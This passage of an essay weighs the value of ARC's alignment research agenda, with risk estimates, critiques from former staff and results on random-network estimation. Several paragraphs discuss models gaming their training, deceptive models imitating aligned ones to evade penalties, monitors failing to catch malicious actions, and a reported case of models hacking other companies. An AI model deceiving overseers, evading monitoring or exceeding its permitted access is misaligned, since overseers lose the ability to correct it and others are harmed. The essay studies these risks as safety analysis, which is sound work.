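He gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so take 25%. Suppose AI takes over in 48% of the cases where they break down and 10.7% of the cases where they don't. Then 12 percentage points of the risk come from the first group and 8 from the second, which makes 20%. Suppose also that success at ARC would remove 60% of the first part and 10% of the second. Finally, suppose that somebody would have a 5% chance of achieving the same thing later without ARC's current work, so that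 this work adds only 5 points to the chance of success. The reduction in risk is:

**0.05 × (0.60 × 12 + 0.10 × 8) = 0.4 percentage points**

The next table changes one value at a time.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that existing methods break down | 25% | 20–30% | 0.33–0.47 |
| Chance of takeover if they do | 48% | 24–72% | 0.22–0.58 |
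| Share of that risk removed by success | 60% | 30–90% | 0.22–0.58 |
| Share of the other risk removed by success | 10% | 0–30% | 0.36–0.48 |
| Points that ARC's current work adds to the chance of success | 5 | 1–9 | 0.08–0.72 |

Christiano's range for the breakdown of existing methods hardly affects the result, which depends most on how much ARC's current work raises the chance of success. That is also the input with the least evidence. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still reach estimates for ARC that differ ninefold.

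This input depends on what would happen if ARC did nothing now. Christiano expects that, if existing methods broke down, people could gain months or years to find new ones, but not decades, and that immediate threats would take up much of their attention. AI systems might help, but their conceptual research might still be "slop", work that looks good but isn't sound. He also thinks researchers already know enough to start, since AI in 2026 closely resembles the kind he described in 2016. ARC's work now would add much less if AI became excellent and trustworthy at theory before existing methods failed.

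The 0.4 points are the whole organisation's contribution, so one more researcher who increased it by 3% would add about 0.012 points. Christiano says very few options compete with ARC's work over the next few years. He adds that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some of the gambles would pay off and the risk would fall greatly. Fifty such projects, each removing 2% of the remaining risk, would reduce the risk from 20% to about 7%, provided they didn't all depend on the same thing.

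### A backup for when other methods fail together

Christiano divides most current alignment research into three kinds, and for each he describes a way all its methods could fail at once. Some researchers study how training affects a model's behaviour in new situations, so they can adjust training to improve that behaviour. But capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. Others monitor models or restrict what they can do. These methods may stop working when people can't recognise a malicious action even after another AI has pointed it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment. Detection would warn people of the danger, but they might have no better response than the methods that had just failed.

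Another project of these kinds may therefore add little in the cases where similar projects fail. ARC's 10% chance of success is valuable mainly because Christiano thinks it would hold up in those cases. Ordinary training can penalise only behaviour that occurs during training, so a deceptive model can avoid the penalty by imitating a good one. ARC wants to train against an estimate of what a model would do in other situations. Christiano thinks this would probably work even if every competitive training method produced models that try to game their training.

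The reconstruction assumed that ARC was equally likely to succeed whether or not existing methods broke down. Suppose instead that ARC's chance is 2% if they break down and 12.7% if they don't, and that half of each figure is due to its current work. The overall chance is still 10%, but the reduction in risk falls from 0.4 points to about 0.12. The same effect changed the best split between the X-ray chemists and the model-builders.

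ARC's success isn't completely independent of other methods' success, because very rapid AI progress would leave everyone less time. Ambitious interpretability, such as Gao's research, is another backup of a similar kind. Christiano says people should judge it in much the same way as ARC's agenda, though he thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed. If the two would mostly succeed in the same circumstances, each makes the other less valuable.

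### Risk from methods that could have worked

Christiano himself gives one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI. But developers might apply them badly and lose control anyway. He says those cases carry enough danger that reducing it should be "the default thing for a technical person to do".

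The strength of this objection depends on where the risk lies. In the reconstruction, 8 of the 20 points came from cases where existing methods could have worked, so a project that applied them better would have to remove 5% of that danger to match ARC. If those cases accounted for 15 points instead, ARC would reduce the total risk by only about 0.23 points, and the other project could match it by removing 1.5% of the 15. Better monitoring at a leading company could plausibly achieve that. Christiano thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do, which suggests there is a lot of such work to do.

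One critic thought Christiano was too generous to existing methods. The critic argued that most of what developers call alignment research is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that there is little reason to expect it to scale. The critic also pointed out that companies had supervised advanced models so little that they took weeks to notice the models hacking other companies. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over, and current models have not reached that point. If the critic is right, a backup is more valuable than Christiano thinks. But poor supervision is also a failure to use existing methods, so the incidents support his argument for working on them too.

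### Doubts from people who worked at ARC

ARC's blog directs readers to a sequence of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025. He doubted that every mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of plus and minus ones, worried him. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it, so ARC had to hold that either it was false or everyone had missed the explanation.

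Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that a network learns from its data. If a model completes "Barack" with "Obama", nothing inside it explains why a man of that name became famous, so an explanation of the model has to include the fact as an unexplained assumption. But if the explanation can also include the assumption that the model behaves well when asked to, it will be useless for detecting a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which assumptions to allow.

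A related problem is deciding what is worth explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned the theory of gravity that explains both. A process that looks for the best explanation might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network where deception is hidden. Matolcsi also asked what ARC would do if a company refused to train a model from scratch and only adjusted one it had made years before, since ARC's process would have missed most of the training.

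An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the agenda rested on an intermediate goal rather than the full plan. ARC might develop a formal theory of explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network would be. Matolcsi answered that even this would require ARC to deal with facts learned from data. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem. The researcher's argument still has some merit, because methods for calculating rare events may be useful elsewhere, but the intermediate goal now looks like a less easy fallback.

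Christiano answered some of these doubts when he returned. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as a network that plays chess, and to take for granted only facts about outside data. It prefers simple facts like "Obama follows Barack" to ones like "this model always behaves well," which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to ration its explanations. A single explanation would cover the structure of the whole network, and the estimator would get more computing time for more detailed questions. He acknowledged that these changes make the agenda look more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. They also mean that ARC could no longer blame a failure to explain a chess network on quirks of the data.

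Matolcsi put the chance of full success at about 0%, and thought his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He admitted he was nervous about sounding overconfident, but said the stakes were so high that he would have decided to work at ARC if he had given any higher figure. This confuses the chance that ARC succeeds with whether he should work there. In the reconstruction, if ARC had a 1% chance of success, half of it due to its current work, the whole organisation would reduce the risk by 0.04 percentage points. Matolcsi could have accepted that figure and still preferred another job. A credence chosen to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is also poor evidence for other people, so it is safer to rely on his detailed objections than on his 0%.

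His objections deserve attention because he had worked on the agenda and left over doubts about it. However, he wrote that he had never fully understood Christiano's thinking, and by 2026 he felt too far from the work to debate the new version.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, partly changed his mind in the other direction. ARC wanted one language for both logical proofs and statistical arguments, and he had thought this confused two unrelated subjects. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see the connection. Suppose a circuit always outputs zero, although almost no random function would. The reason might be a provable fact about one part of the circuit or a statistical tendency in how its parts combine, so a complete account of such surprises would need to cover both.

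Vaintrob now considers this an interesting and potentially useful question, but he did not conclude that ARC would answer it. He still expected ARC's most general aims to run into limits from logic and cryptography, and he thought its results were not yet exciting enough to show that the field was productive. Winer takes the cryptographic worry seriously. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its outputs. If a network's weights could hide its workings this way, studying them after training would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the network during training. This reliance on watching training makes Matolcsi's question about older models more pressing.

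### Results on random networks

ARC's early experiments used small language models with one to four layers. Its mechanistic methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs beat simple sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that also ran the model. ARC then turned to simpler, untrained networks with random weights. It reasons that trained networks contain the same kind of disorder plus additional structure, so researchers should learn to handle the disorder first.

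The main result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer combines the previous layer's numbers using weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. To estimate the network's average output over random inputs, the researchers started with a statistical description of the inputs and worked out how each layer would change it. The description consists of "cumulants". The first are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking one more order of cumulant makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but multiplies the computation required by roughly the width of the network.

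They proved that for networks of any fixed depth, when the required accuracy is high enough, sampling takes longer than their best method by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers networks whose fixed functions are polynomials, and experiments with more common functions gave similar results. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to lose to sampling.

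The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have found no such event. The researchers also used only calculated estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

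ARC then invited outsiders to do better through a contest on AIcrowd. The first main phase used networks with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), the contestant jamesrahenry describes a mechanistic method whose error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method. Its error was still nearly eight times that of a method that runs a carefully spaced set of inputs through the network. This doesn't show that sampling is better at every compute budget, because the contest gave no extra credit for using less than a tenth of the computation it allowed.

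For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. This is a reasonable way to attract better algorithms, but it makes the second phase a weaker test of ARC's bet, so anyone judging the agenda should count the results of both phases.

Trained networks remain much harder. ARC has published a collection of very small ones called AlgZoo, including one with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that doing so would be a huge milestone. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it in an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on real-world data or on deciding what behaviour the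 estimator should reward.

The results with random networks show that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling, which was far from obvious. They provide much less evidence for the second bet, because a network with random weights has no learned structure to explain. These experiments therefore can't show whether finding explanations takes much more compute than training.

### Whether ARC would know within a year

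Christiano says that if ARC fails, there is a "significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now pursuing a specific and falsifiable bet. Finding out early could save ARC years of work. If the agenda would otherwise take five years and 60% of failures became clear after one, ARC would stop after a year 54% of the time, and the project's average length would fall from five years to 2.8. If the project continued past the first year, its chance of success would rise from 10% to about 22%.

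But Christiano's statement is a forecast, not a rule for when to stop. He has said that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does, which is a useful criterion, but he hasn't named a result that ARC must achieve by a particular date. On its website, ARC says only that it expects to continue with similar problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out.

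The first bet is harder to test than the second, because if researchers fail to find an explanation, someone else might still find it later. They can test the second by comparing the compute needed to explain a small trained network with the compute needed to train it.

ARC could, for example, give itself a year to explain several AlgZoo networks with one general method, using about as much compute as it took to train them. Suppose ARC would pass this test 70% of the time if the agenda will eventually succeed and 25% of the time if it won't. Passing would raise a 10% credence to about 24%, and failing would lower it to about 4%. Even 4% might justify some further work on a backup nobody else was providing, so ARC would also need to decide in advance how low its credence must fall before its researchers should switch to other work.

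Outsiders can at least follow this test better than they could MIRI's private research after 2017. ARC has published its algorithms, its code and the problems it can't solve, and it has paid strangers to try to beat its methods. A funder who thinks Christiano's 10% is too high can therefore check the published work instead of relying only on his confidence.
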